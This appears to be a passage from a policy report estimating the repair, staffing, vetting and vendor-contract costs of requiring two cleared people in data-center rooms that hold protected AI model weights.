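Services that run trained models can recover faster still. Li and colleagues restored a large model running on 80 chips in 10.2 seconds after one chip failed, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart. Their method assumes that the failed chip may never return to service.

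Interruptions still cost a great deal. The usual guide to how often a job should save its state is Young's formula:

$$T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

At the Llama 3 failure rate, a job spanning the whole example site would have a failure every 30 minutes on average. If each checkpoint takes 30 seconds to save, the job should save one every 5.5 minutes. It would then lose about 9% of its time to saving and another 9% to redoing lost work, not counting restarts. A company can cut this loss by saving faster, but changing the entry rule would not affect it.

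### How long a broken server stays out

None of these logs divides a repair into stages. In a simulation in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) assume that a hardware repair takes three to five days, and add that this may be too short for hardware in high demand. The stages below are a guess at what could add up to an average of about three days. They include a half-hour wait for a crew, based on six people working in pairs, and 15 minutes of entry checks per visit.

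| Stage | Memory module, part on site | GPU board, vendor repair |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault remotely | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Waiting for a crew | 30 minutes | 1 hour, over two visits |
| Entry checks | 15 minutes | 30 minutes, over two visits |
| Work at the rack | 1 hour | 2 hours, over two visits |
| Waiting for the part or the vendor | None | 4 days |
| Testing before return to service | 4 hours | 8 hours |
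| Total | 7.75 hours | 111.5 hours |

With 60% of failures in the last column, the average repair takes 70 hours. A two-person rule mainly affects the crew wait and the checks, which make up 10% of the short repair and just over 1% of the long one.

The checks add more than 15 minutes of delay because they also keep crews busy for longer. If the one-hour visits at the example site grow to 75 minutes, with three pairs on shift and two visits an hour, the average wait for a crew rises from 27 minutes to an hour and three quarters. At one visit an hour, which is closer to what the logs support, the average wait with 75-minute visits is about seven minutes.

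Some server outages involve no visit. On Delta, one GPU fault took a server out of service for 23 hours because staff let its other jobs finish before rebooting it. Delta's servers were available 99.5% of the time. At the example site, the same availability would mean about 62 servers out of service at any moment, from all causes.

### What slower repair costs

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of servers out:

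$$L = \lambda W$$

λ is the number of servers that fail each day, W is the average number of days each one stays out, and L is the average number out at any time. The law holds for any pattern of failures, as long as the averages are stable.

At the example site, λ is 12.5 per day. If each repair takes three days, an average of 37.5 servers are out of service, or 0.3% of the site. If every repair takes four hours longer, the average rises to 39.6, which is about two more servers, or 0.017% of the site's capacity.

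At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a server is worth $24 an hour, and the four-hour delay costs about $440,000 a year. Each extra hour on the average repair adds $110,000 a year, or about $73,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and $183,000 at $5. The rental price overstates the loss if the company has no other use for the server, and understates it if a delay to its next model would cost more than the computing time.

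Delays from pairing are well below four hours. Because jobs resume on spare servers, a slow repair normally idles only the broken server. A fourth pair of technicians would therefore save roughly $150,000 a year in waiting, about an eighth of what the pair costs, so three pairs are enough.

At the same price, putting off night repairs until 8 a.m. would cost $230,000 a year. If nobody went in between midnight and 8 a.m., a third of visits would wait an average of four hours. With 1.6 visits per failure, that would add about two hours to the average repair. The day crews would have to do the extra work, but the site would not need a pair on the night shift for repairs.

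Vendor delays could cost much more. If the manufacturer's engineer had to wait an extra day for permission to enter on 60% of repairs, the site would lose $1.6 million a year.

### Where the estimate breaks

All of this assumes that a spare is available. If failures are independent, the number of servers out of service follows a Poisson distribution, and 60 spares would cover the example site more than 99.9% of the time. Real sites keep far more, and IBM's 10% would be 1,250 servers. Cui and colleagues emulated larger systems with Delta's availability and estimated that clusters would need 5 to 20% spare capacity, which would cost over $1 million a month in their example. They also found that raising availability from 99.5 to 99.9% would cut the required spare capacity by three quarters.

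Spares cost more than slow repairs. At $3 per GPU-hour, each idle spare server costs $210,000 a year, so 60 cost $12.6 million. The cost is lower if spares run small jobs, but then they may be busy when a large job needs them. This was a problem on the B200 cluster, where training needed 60 of the 63 servers and operators often kept the other three busy with small jobs, partly to keep suspect machines out of the main run. In another episode, the site had replaced hardware but not renewed the GPU licenses, so the servers couldn't rejoin and retries failed for hours.

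When no spare is left, one missing server can stop the whole job. If the job spans the example site, the stoppage costs $300,000 an hour. A single four-hour wait for a cleared pair would then cost $1.2 million, nearly three times the yearly cost of making every repair four hours slower. Many jobs can restart on fewer servers, which limits the loss. A site could also keep a cleared pair on call for failures that stop a job and let other repairs wait.

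Failures in shared equipment use up spares fastest. If a switch serving 32 servers fails, four extra hours of downtime cost only about $3,100 in idle machines, but the failure takes up about half of the 60 spares. A cooling fault that takes out 200 servers would require more spares than there are. Of Delta's eight system-wide outages, three came from the network, two from the file system and none from a GPU, so the worst delays may start with equipment that server failure rates don't cover.

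The figures from Delta, IBM and the B200 cluster come from servers with at most eight GPUs. NVIDIA's newer rack-scale systems join 72 GPUs so tightly that one failure can make the whole group unusable for a large job. Arfeen and colleagues simulated a cluster of 32,000 GPUs and found that with 0.1% of the GPUs failed, only 94% of the cluster remained usable when jobs ran in groups of 64. In a simulated 15-day period, more than 0.1% of the GPUs were down 81% of the time. If each of the example site's 12.5 daily failures idled 72 GPUs instead of eight, the four-hour delay would cost up to $3.9 million a year. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a group keep working without its failed GPUs, which would remove most of that cost.

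Bursts of failures are worse than a high average rate because the repair time itself grows. Arfeen and colleagues cite a cluster of 16,000 GPUs where the failure rate varied sevenfold over time. If the example site ran at seven times its normal failure rate for a week, technicians would face nearly six visits an hour, and three pairs working under a task-level rule could finish only three an hour. By the end of the week, the backlog would leave about 300 more servers out of service, 2.4% of the site, at a cost of around $600,000. The same six people could just about keep up if they worked alone, or under a room-level rule if the broken servers were all in one hall.

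New clusters can stay in that state for longer. At vivo, the daily failure rate was 2% early on, 20 times its later level. At that rate, 250 servers a day would fail at the example site, three-day repairs would keep 750 out of service, and a four-hour delay would cost about $720,000 a month. Technicians would make about 400 visits a day, more than any staffing plan in the previous section could handle in pairs. vivo also found that repaired machines were more likely to fail again, and kept them out of large training runs.

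A company can avoid much of this cost by testing new servers and replacing the weak ones before any protected weights reach the room. The two-person rule then need not apply during the months when hardware fails most often, but the site would have to inspect the hardware for tampering before bringing in the weights.

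## Night shifts: operator surveys and studies of working in pairs

The labor estimates so far assume that a site can fill every post. At the example site, a task-level rule that keeps repair waits at five minutes needs 20 more people, all of them cleared and some of them always on nights. Data center operators already struggle to fill jobs that don't require a clearance.

### What the staffing surveys show

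The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues) found that 53% of 607 operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% of 650 a year earlier. If both groups were random samples, a change that large would happen by chance about one time in 80. A third of operators had trouble keeping staff, the same share as in 2025, and 28% had lost people to competitors. Respondents reported skills gaps most often among electrical staff and among junior and mid-level operations staff (38% of 572 for each), and the latter are probably the group closest to night technicians. Donnellan and colleagues think large AI sites are adding to the shortage because these sites need more people and different skills.

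*Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) reports on a separate Uptime Institute survey of 864 respondents, conducted between July and September 2025. Of the 318 who named their greatest challenges, with two choices allowed, 37% chose hiring and 23% chose keeping staff. According to Uptime Institute (2025), 57% listed junior and mid-level operations staff among the roles with the highest turnover. Colocation companies, which rent out data center space, lose these workers faster than companies that run their own buildings, despite offering shorter shifts and more mentoring. AI companies that rent space would probably have the same problem if they relied on the operator's technicians.

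These surveys are a weak guide to the night shift. They cover whether hiring is hard, but not how many jobs are vacant or which shifts are short-staffed. Few respondents work nights. In the 2025 staffing survey, 23% of those who gave a job title were senior executives and 6% were critical facilities operations staff. Respondents choose to take part and can skip questions, and Uptime sells advice on data center staffing. Only 19% of the companies are in the US and Canada, while the example site's wage figures are American. The surveys support the conclusion that hiring is difficult and may be getting harder, but they don't show how much longer it would take to hire 20 technicians.

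### How many people work a shift now

Uptime Institute grades data centers from Tier I to Tier IV by how well their power and cooling systems handle maintenance and failures. Its *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010) sets a minimum staff presence that rises with the tier.

| Tier | Power and cooling | Minimum staff presence |
|---|---|---|
| I | Site shuts down for maintenance | Someone assigned full or part time |
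| II | Some spare components, but site still shuts down for maintenance | One shift, five days a week |
| III | Staff can service any component without a shutdown | One qualified person at all hours |
| IV | Site also keeps running when any one component fails | Two qualified people on every shift |

The standard is old, but Van Loo (2015) gave much the same advice five years later in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, recommending at least one or two qualified operators on site at all hours for Tiers III and IV. These operators are power and cooling staff, not server technicians. The standard excludes safety and security, so its minimum covers only the staff needed to keep the building running. A Tier III site can meet that minimum with one person working alone all night.

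AI companies tend to announce how many permanent jobs a site will create, but not how many people will work there at night. Microsoft had three people on duty at night during a 2023 Azure outage in Australia, which is one of the few public staffing figures for a large cloud site. Three people can form only one pair, so under a two-person rule they could keep only one room open at a time.

A shift can also have enough people but too few who are qualified to do the work. Van Loo describes a site with two to three people on every shift where only two people on the whole staff were qualified to operate the equipment. When the others found a fault, they had to call someone in. Of the sites Uptime had assessed, 7% had too few people, and about twice as many had people without adequate qualifications. The same problem could arise under a two-person rule if a shift had four technicians but only one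 was cleared.

### Work that already takes two people

US federal rules forbid working alone only for some jobs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule for electric power work requires at least two employees for most work on lines and equipment energized at more than 600 volts, though one person may do routine switching if site conditions make it safe. Servers run on lower voltages, so the jobs this rule covers are mostly in substations and switchgear rooms. Those rooms don't normally hold model weights, so the rule does little to offset the cost of pairing staff in the server halls.

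Some operators go beyond the legal minimum. An opinion article by a contributor to the trade magazine Mission Critical also defends paired shifts on safety grounds, arguing that someone who tries to fix a fault without waiting for help often makes it worse. The article concerns power and cooling, but a site that follows its advice already pays for two facilities engineers on every shift. Clearing both would give the site a pair for emergencies at little extra cost.

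Lifting matters more in the server halls. An eight-GPU server such as NVIDIA's DGX H100 weighs about 130 kg. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends that one person lift no more than 23 kg, even under ideal conditions. Technicians move such a server with a mechanical lift, and two of them usually guide it in or out of the rack.

Judging by the failure logs, the example site has between 22 and 42 visits a day, about 15 of them to remove a server for vendor repair or to put one back. The table shows how much a task-level rule adds to technicians' hours in the room, depending on whether those 15 visits already take two people for the full hour or only for 15 minutes of lifting.

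| Visits per day | Second person already needed for | Person-hours without the rule | Person-hours with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | The whole of 15 visits | 37 | 44 | 19% |
| 22 | 15 minutes of 15 visits | 26 | 44 | 71% |
| 42 | The whole of 15 visits | 57 | 84 | 47% |
| 42 | 15 minutes of 15 visits | 46 | 84 | 84% |

The earlier estimate of a 100% increase assumed that one technician could do every job alone. The 15-minute rows are probably closer to the truth, because a technician who has helped with a lift can then do something else. A site where vendors repair GPU boards in the rack would have fewer lifts and would save less. These figures are hours of work, and the number of people on shift won't fall in proportion, because the site still needs enough pairs for its busy hours.

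### What vetting does to the roster

Every technician who counts towards the pair needs SenL-5 clearance. Under the access agreements in the SL5 draft, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs from SenL-3 up, give notice of travel from SenL-4 up, and accept restrictions on later employment at SenL-5. A technician who could earn similar pay at an ordinary data center may well turn down a job with these conditions. The company can raise pay, but that makes each post more expensive and doesn't shorten the vetting.

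Under the 13-month rescreening interval that Thiergart and colleagues set, a roster of 40 technicians would need about 37 rescreenings a year, or one every ten days. If each ran two weeks late and the technician lost access in the meantime, the site would lose about 3.5% of its cleared hours, nearly as much as it loses to sickness. It can avoid this by starting each rescreening early and spreading the dates out. The draft also calls for rescreening when monitoring turns up a concern and for suspending access when there are signs of risk, and the site can't plan for these.

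Replacing a technician who leaves also takes longer. The draft allows provisional access during vetting, but only with extra controls, so a new hire probably can't serve as half of a pair until vetting is finished. By Little's law, used earlier to calculate the number of broken servers, the average number of vacancies is the number of people who leave each year multiplied by the years it takes to replace one. The table applies this to the ten people who keep a single pair on duty. The turnover rates and replacement times are assumptions.

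| Staff leaving each year | Three months to replace | Six months to replace | Twelve months to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 vacancies | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |

With one vacancy, nine people have to cover 17,520 hours a year. At 1,750 working hours each, they would need to work about 11% overtime, and Van Loo advises staying below 10%. With two vacancies, overtime rises to about 25%. At time and a half, covering one vacancy costs the employer about $105,000 a year in wages, less than the roughly $120,000 saved by the empty job, but it puts a burden on the remaining staff. Van Loo describes an understaffed site whose technicians were well qualified but showed signs of fatigue because their overtime far exceeded the limit.

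A company can instead hire before people leave. Keeping an eleventh person on a ten-person roster adds $120,000 a year to the $1.2 million the roster already costs, and covers an average of one vacancy. That seems cheap, and a company that expects slow vetting would probably do it.

### When someone calls in sick

At the 4% sickness rate used earlier, absences would leave a one-person post empty on about 44 shifts a year and a pair incomplete on roughly twice as many. A third cleared person on each shift nearly eliminates incomplete pairs.

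| Cleared people scheduled | Chance that fewer than two arrive | Shifts affected per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | 86 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.02% | One every three or four years |

The calculation assumes that people fall ill independently. A virus that spreads through a crew, or a snowstorm that closes the road, would make joint absences more common than calculated.

The example site has at least four people on every shift, so it would almost never have to close its rooms, but it could still lose capacity. When six people work in three fixed pairs, one absence leaves two pairs and a person with no partner, which would happen on about 22% of shifts. Two pairs can barely keep up with the site's two visits an hour, so a few jobs would usually be waiting at the end of the shift. With spare servers available, that delay costs little, and accepting it costs less than scheduling a seventh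 person every night.

Mission Critical gives a sample roster for a site that keeps one pair on duty. Six people work five eight-hour shifts a week, three work four ten-hour shifts, and a tenth covers everyone else's vacation, sickness and training. By the figures used here, the first nine would be away for about 3,000 hours a year, but the tenth works only 1,750. The ten-hour shifts overlap with others and can cover some of the gap, but the site would have to cover the rest with overtime.

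Shift length also affects how easily a site can find cover. With eight-hour shifts, someone on duty can stay four hours late and someone from the next shift can come in four hours early, so nobody works more than 12 hours. With 12-hour shifts, the site has to call in someone on a day off. Uptime Institute consultants often find that staff prefer 12-hour shifts because they bring more overtime pay and longer blocks of time off. They also report an industry consensus that working beyond 12 hours harms the business more than sending people home, although many operators still exceed that limit. Under a two-person rule, sending one member of a pair home closes the room, which makes it more tempting to keep a tired technician at work.

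### Does the second person help with the work?

A second technician might speed up the repair or catch mistakes, and either would offset part of the cost. If the second technician does neither, the site is paying someone only to watch.

In Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages over the past three years. Asked how, 59% of 199 chose staff failing to follow procedures, the most common answer. APMdigest's *Data center outages becoming less frequent*, which covered the previous year's analysis, reported that the share of human-error outages caused by ignored procedures had risen ten percentage points in a year.

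These numbers are of little use for judging the value of a second person. They are shares of outages, so they don't show the number of errors per visit, and they don't separate people working alone from people working in pairs. Human error is also hard to identify. Uptime Institute points out that a maintenance mistake may be the reason a generator fails to start, but operators usually record a power failure. Still, a partner could plausibly catch skipped steps. Mission Critical makes this argument by comparing technicians to airline pilots, who work through checklists together. The argument may apply especially well at a site that bans laptops, where technicians would have to rely on paper or memory.

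*Patrol Staffing in San Diego* (Boydstun, Sherry and Moelter, 1977) compared patrol cars carrying one officer with cars carrying two. The one-officer cars did their work about as well, were at least as safe, and cost much less to field. If a lone officer takes 20% longer on a call, as Green and Kolesar assumed, a call that takes a pair one hour uses 2 officer-hours, compared with 1.2 for an officer alone, so the pair uses 67% more labor.

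The same ratio might hold for a repair in which the second technician fetches parts and holds cables. It would be higher under a strict task-level rule, because someone whose job is to watch can't also fetch parts. The San Diego trial compared fixed pairs with lone officers who could call for another car when they needed one. A technician at a site without the rule can similarly ask a colleague for help with a lift, whereas the two-person rule requires pairs even for easy jobs.

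The trial didn't measure how well a partner catches errors. Studies of hospital nurses are more useful, because many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient gets it. *Administering restricted medications in hospital* (Kruse, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) compared drug rounds by one nurse and by two. With two nurses, errors fell from about 3.0 to 2.1 per 1,000 doses. If the second nurse spent a minute on each dose, preventing one error would take about 19 hours of extra nursing time.

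Pairs of nurses catch some kinds of mistakes more reliably than others. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted errors in a simulated emergency. Nurses working alone noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs noticed it every time. Pairs caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight only 33% of the time, compared with 9% for nurses alone. Pulling the wrong server is probably like using the wrong vial, since anyone who compares the label with the work order can see the mistake. A badly seated connector is more like the wrong dose because it is harder to spot.

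Results on real wards are less encouraging. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports on 5,140 observed doses given by nurses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 doses, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases. The first nurse nearly always shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the answer. Errors did not differ significantly between doses that got the required double check and the 231 that did not, though with so few unchecked doses the study could have missed a modest benefit. When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, but that could be because more careful nurses chose to check.

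Technicians would have to follow a two-person rule thousands of times a year, and watchers may soon stop paying close attention. A site that wants to reduce mistakes would have to give the second person a specific task, such as checking the server's serial number against the work order before the first person touches anything, which takes perhaps a minute. The nursing studies suggest that just having someone present is much less reliable. They also concern honest mistakes, so they can't show whether a watcher would notice a colleague tampering with a machine.

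By a rough calculation, the task-level rule would nearly pay for itself at the example site if watchers prevented two stoppages of a site-wide job each year. The rule adds $1.2 million a year with three pairs on shift. A mistake that stopped a job running across the whole site would cost $300,000 an hour, or about $570,000 if the job took 1.9 hours to recover, the median that Lablup measured for automatic restarts.

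At two visits an hour, the site has 17,520 visits a year. If technicians accidentally stopped a site-wide job on one visit in 1,000, there would be about 18 stoppages a year, and the watcher would need to prevent 12% of them to break even. At one in 10,000, there would be fewer than two, and preventing all of them wouldn't cover the watcher's cost. The rate probably varies widely between sites, but a company could estimate its own by checking how often a job failed while someone was working on a nearby rack.

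## Remote-hands and vendor contracts: terms and prices

The labor estimates assume that the example site sends its own cleared technicians to every repair. Many AI developers have no such crew. They rent space or whole clusters, and employees of a landlord, cloud company or server maker handle the hardware. The contracts with these companies would have to include a two-person rule and specify who hires the second person and who pays.

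### Who employs the second person

In a colocation building, the developer owns or leases the servers and rents the room. It can send its own staff or order remote hands from the landlord. According to Equinix's *Pricing and Invoices*, one technician handles most requests at its sites, and if a job needs more, the developer pays for each technician's recorded time. Under a two-person rule, the landlord would supply the second technician and the developer's labor bill would double. Equinix also asks for a separate order for each cage, so a developer with eight cages couldn't combine small jobs across them.

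When a developer rents a whole cluster, the cloud provider usually owns the servers, and its staff or contractors repair them as part of the rental price. The provider would hire the second person and recover the cost by charging more for the GPUs. The most expensive staffing plan for the example site, at $2.4 million a year, would add about a quarter of a cent per GPU-hour, or 0.1% of the $3 rental price assumed earlier. Getting the provider's technicians through the developer's vetting would be harder than paying that increase.

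Customers sometimes buy remote hands through a reseller. Under HPE's *Service Description*, the server maker resells the remote hands of the colocation company that runs the building, and that company can change the hourly rate during the contract. A customer who wanted two vetted technicians would need HPE to pass the requirement on to the colocation company, with which the customer may have no agreement.

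Field engineers who do warranty repairs work for the server maker or one of its subcontractors. Warranty terms vary, but the maker has little reason to send two people to a job that one can do, so the site has to find the escort. Landlords also sell this service. STACK's *Remote Hands* (2025), for example, lists escorting and observing vendors and outside technicians. One escort is already standard advice. *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021), an Uptime Institute report, recommended that only approved, sponsored and escorted vendors enter a computer room. Read strictly, the SL5 draft adds a second escort, and the tenant would probably pay for both. A large buyer could instead ask the manufacturer to station engineers at the site and have them vetted. A cleared engineer needs no escort and counts as one of the two people required.

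### What landlords charge

Several operators publish hourly rates. EdgeConneX's *Remote Hands Solution Brief* (2023) lists escorting among its non-technical tasks, which cost less than work inside a machine. Flexential's *Remote Hands service* charges one rate for all tasks, including providing a dedicated escort for a visitor. 365 Data Centers' *Remote Hands Policy* (2022) gives a rate for customers who have used up the hours in their service plan. The other two US price lists, 165 Halsey Street's *Remote Hands* and Tier.Net's *Remote Hands Rates*, come from smaller operators.

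| Operator and service | Weekday, daytime, per hour | Other times, per hour | Smallest charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeConneX, escort or simple task | $150 | $250 | 1 hour |
| EdgeConneX, work inside a machine | $250, plus $150 per dispatch | Same | 1 hour |
| Flexential, any task | $220 | No separate rate | 1 hour |
| 365 Data Centers | $165 | $165 | 30 minutes, or 2 hours after hours |
| 165 Halsey Street | $150 | $225 | 1 hour, or 4 hours overnight and at weekends |
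| Tier.Net's *Remote Hands Rates* | $125 | $165 in Charlotte, $250 in Ashburn | 15 minutes by day, 30 to 60 minutes after hours |

Government records show similar prices. A City of Santa Ana contract record includes a price list from the cloud company Virtustream, with an hour of remote hands at $150. A second column, probably the city's own price, lists $139.50. In Britain, Node4's *Colocation Schedule document* (2023) priced extra work at £80 an hour during supported hours. At other times, the first hour cost £240 and each further hour £120.

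Customers who commit to a number of hours pay less. Equinix offers discounts of 5% to 40% on prepaid hours, and Iron Mountain's *Smart Hands spec sheet* (2019) gave typical rates of about $200 an hour for occasional use and $100 on a monthly retainer. H5 Data Centers' *Data Center Solutions Remote Hands* includes a plan with unlimited hours for a fixed monthly fee. Under such a plan, the landlord would bear the cost of the second technician until it raised the fee.

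The largest deals are private, and some providers have removed prices they once published. Equinix's billing guide has no dollar rate. Customers see an estimate before they order, and according to Equinix's *Support Plan Packages*, those with a price agreement keep their rates until it expires. HPE's rate is in each customer's contract. Node4's *Colocation Schedule document* (2024) refers to rates "agreed between the parties in advance" instead of the prices the company used to list. 365 Data Centers' *Remote Hands Policy* (2024) no longer includes the $165 rate that the 2022 version gave for hours beyond a service plan.

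A tenant with 12,500 servers would negotiate its own price, so the table probably overstates what it would pay for an ordinary technician. But the table also leaves out the cost of vetting, which the landlord would pass on to the tenant.

### A two-hour vendor visit

Suppose a manufacturer's engineer spends two hours replacing a part, and the warranty covers the engineer's time. Under the simplest terms in use today, the tenant puts the engineer on the access list, the engineer works alone, and the landlord bills nothing. The table compares that arrangement with one escort and with the two authorized people that a strict reading of the SL5 draft requires. It assumes the landlord charges its published rate for each person.

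| Who goes in | People in the room | Hours billed | EdgeConneX, weekday | EdgeConneX, night or weekend | Flexential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 1 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Engineer and one escort | 2 | 2 | $300 | $500 | $440 |
| Engineer and two authorized people | 3 | 4 | $600 | $1,000 | $880 |

Minimum charges can matter more than the hourly rate. On a Sunday, 165 Halsey Street's four-hour minimum would bring the bill for two hours of work to $900 with one escort and $1,800 with two.

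None of these prices includes a SenL-5 clearance. To supply a pair at any hour, the landlord would need about ten cleared people. At the $13,000 a year assumed earlier for each person's training and vetting, that adds $130,000 a year, even if no vendor ever comes. Over 100 visits a year, that is $1,300 a visit, more than the pair's labor at any EdgeConneX or Flexential rate in the table. Small tenants would therefore pay far more per visit than large ones, unless several of them accepted the same clearance and shared the cleared staff.

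At the example site, about 7.5 failures a day need a vendor repair. If the manufacturer's engineers did each repair in the rack in one two-hour visit, they would make about 2,740 visits a year. At Flexential's rate, one escort per visit would cost $1.2 million a year, and two would cost $2.4 million.

The site would do much better to use its own staff. Each visit takes two hours of an escort's time, about as long as a technician would have spent removing the server for repair elsewhere and reinstalling it, so one escort adds almost no labor. The second authorized person adds 15 hours a day, which costs $375,000 a year at $600,000 per post.

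Under a room-level rule, any cleared technician already working in the room counts as the second person, so much of that person's time adds no cost. If vendors took over 15 of the site's 48 daily visits, the remaining work would keep at least one technician present about 75% of the time in a single hall, but only 16% of the time in any one of eight rooms. The second person would then cost about $95,000 a year in the single hall and $315,000 in the eight rooms. The site could lower this cost by booking vendor visits together. When two engineers work in the same room, each with an escort, the escorts are the two authorized people, so two visits take four people instead of six.

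At $220 an hour, $600,000 buys about 2,700 hours of escorts, or 7.5 hours a day for a year. Paying the landlord for escorts is cheaper than hiring them only if a developer needs less time than that, and it works only if the landlord has cleared people to send.

### Terms that would have to change

**Response times.** EdgeConneX promises technical help within two hours at any time of day, but it classes escorting as non-technical work, for which it promises a response within four hours on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. A manufacturer's engineer arriving at 6 p.m. on a Friday might have no escort until 8 a.m. on Monday. Leaving a server idle for those 62 hours would cost about $1,500 at the assumed rental price, more than a pair of escorts would cost at the weekend rate.

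Flexential puts vendor escorts in its lowest priority class, where staff acknowledge requests by the next business day. It also asks customers to book jobs longer than an hour two weeks ahead, which would include this two-hour visit. The earlier repair estimate allowed four days for parts and vendors. If every vendor repair at the example site took ten days longer, an average of 75 more servers would be out of service, which would use up all 60 spares and cost about $16 million a year. No site of this size would buy escorts this way, but a smaller tenant on standard terms might have no alternative.

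Equinix doesn't promise a fixed turnaround time. According to its *Smart Hands FAQs*, turnaround depends partly on how busy the site is. Customers can request faster service for a fee, and Equinix may approve the request or offer another time. H5's 15-minute response and Iron Mountain's 30-minute acknowledgement cover only the reply to a request, not the technician's arrival. A developer with a two-person rule would need the landlord to commit to having two cleared people at the door within a set time, at any hour when the manufacturer's engineer might come.

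**Liability for delay.** Iron Mountain's 2019 terms waived the charge if its staff missed the 30-minute acknowledgement. The waiver is a reasonable remedy when the delay idles one server, which costs $24 an hour, but it is worth very little if a late escort holds up a job across the whole example site, at $300,000 an hour. A landlord is unlikely to accept that risk for a service it sells at $220 an hour, so the developer will probably have to cover it with spares or its own on-call pair.

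If the manufacturer's engineer arrives on time and waits two hours for an escort, the response time in the warranty should stop running at arrival, and the manufacturer will want payment for a wasted trip. This seldom comes up now because an engineer on the access list can go in without an escort.

**Named and vetted staff.** Landlords usually send whoever is on shift. A stricter contract could follow MA-5, the US government's control for maintenance staff in NIST's catalogue. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Maintenance Personnel*, MA-5 requires an organization to keep a list of authorized maintenance people or companies. Anyone without the right clearance needs an escort who is fully cleared and technically qualified. Before an uncleared person starts work, staff must wipe the machine's volatile memory and remove or disconnect its permanent storage, or use other safeguards where that isn't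 possible.

The SL5 draft has no maintenance section yet, but Thiergart and colleagues expect the full standard to include most controls from existing high-security baselines, so MA-5 would probably apply. If disconnecting the drives took 15 minutes and refitting them took another 15, the two-hour visit would last two and a half hours, and the pair would cost $1,100 at Flexential's rate instead of $880.

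An older Defense Department rule, STIG Viewer's *PRMP-2 Maintenance Personnel*, requires the escort to record the visitor's identity, employer and clearance, the escort's own name, the system, the start and stop times, and a summary of the work. A site could use the same list to meet the SL5 draft's requirement to log everything a visitor does. If the contract specified it, the site and vendor could also use this record to settle who caused a delay.

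Crown Hosting Data Centres, which rents space to British public bodies, offers technicians with Security Check clearance at any hour, and Crown Commercial Service's *Crown Hosting* lists escorting among their tasks. But under Contracts Finder's *Crown Hosting Framework Agreement Schedule 3.2 Pricing*, customers in Secret or Top Secret halls can't order the landlord's "Intelligent hands" service until the two sides agree on a new version of it. These customers also commit to at least 24 months and pay a percentage on top of the rent for the extra security. The percentages and nearly all the other prices are redacted in the published copy. A surcharge on rent would suit paired entry better than an hourly fee, since most of the landlord's cost is keeping a cleared pair available.

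The developer would need the right to turn away a substitute engineer without losing warranty cover or paying for the trip, because manufacturers send whichever engineer is free, and the approved one may be ill or on another job. The manufacturer will want to limit this right, for example by requiring a guaranteed number of approved engineers in the region, whom the developer would have to vet in good time. MA-5's guidance allows temporary credentials for vendor staff who come at short notice, but the SL5 draft lets only people with SenL-5 clearance enter without an escort.

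When the landlord's own technicians do the work, an uncleared substitute can add labor as well as delay. If one member of a cleared pair is away, the other has to escort the substitute, and on the strict reading of the two-person rule the site needs a third person.

### Escorts without technical skill

The cheapest way to supply a second person is to hire someone with a clearance and little technical training. Microsoft's contractors did this for remote work on government systems. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China had for years helped maintain Defense Department cloud systems under the supervision of "digital escorts", US personnel with security clearances. The engineer described the job and sent commands, which the escort entered into the government's system.

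Insight Global, one of the contractors, advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret-level clearance, and the advertisement listed specific technical skills as "highly preferred". One escort on its team of about 50 said the team handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China.

That wage is less than half the $39.36 average used earlier for a technician. With the same allowances for benefits, training and vetting, a post filled at $18 an hour would cost about $310,000 a year instead of $600,000, before any contractor's fee. Indy Crowley, a Microsoft program manager who promoted the escort idea, told ProPublica that defense officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly, but that the company considered the labor cost prohibitive.

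Microsoft got limited supervision for $18 an hour. Matthew Erickson, a former engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data. An escort who suspected something could end the session and report it, but Erickson said that escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. A current escort said much the same, and that the training didn't fix this.

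Microsoft disputed this account, saying that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems, that cleared escorts received specific training, and that an internal review process checked requests. Insight Global said that it tested candidates' technical ability. Days after the report, Microsoft told customers that engineers in China would no longer support Defense Department cloud services. This addressed the objection to the engineers' location, but it didn't commit the company to giving up escorts or hiring more skilled ones. Microsoft also maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but a security plan that ProPublica later obtained didn't mention foreign engineers.

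Remote escorts typed the commands themselves, so the engineer could do nothing without them. In a server room, the visiting field engineer holds the tools, and the escort can only watch and object. But physical work is easier to follow than a script. After an hour's briefing, someone could check that the engineer opens the right server, brings in only the listed part and hands over the old one. Judging whether the new part or its firmware is sound takes much more knowledge, probably more than most technicians have.

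In September 2025 the Defense Department tightened its rules for cloud companies. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted. An AI company that adopted the same qualification requirement could not use $18 escorts. If EdgeConneX charged its technical rate for a qualified escort, a two-hour weekday visit would cost $650 instead of $300. If both members of the pair had to be qualified, it would cost $1,300 instead of $600.

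## Outage reports: recovery when few people can enter

A routine repair usually idles one server, but in an outage a power or cooling fault stops many together, and some won't restart until someone goes to them. Staff have to work quickly because backup batteries last for minutes and a hall full of running servers heats up fast once the cooling stops. Pairing technicians halves the number of machines a shift can work on at once, which matters far more in those minutes than during routine repairs.

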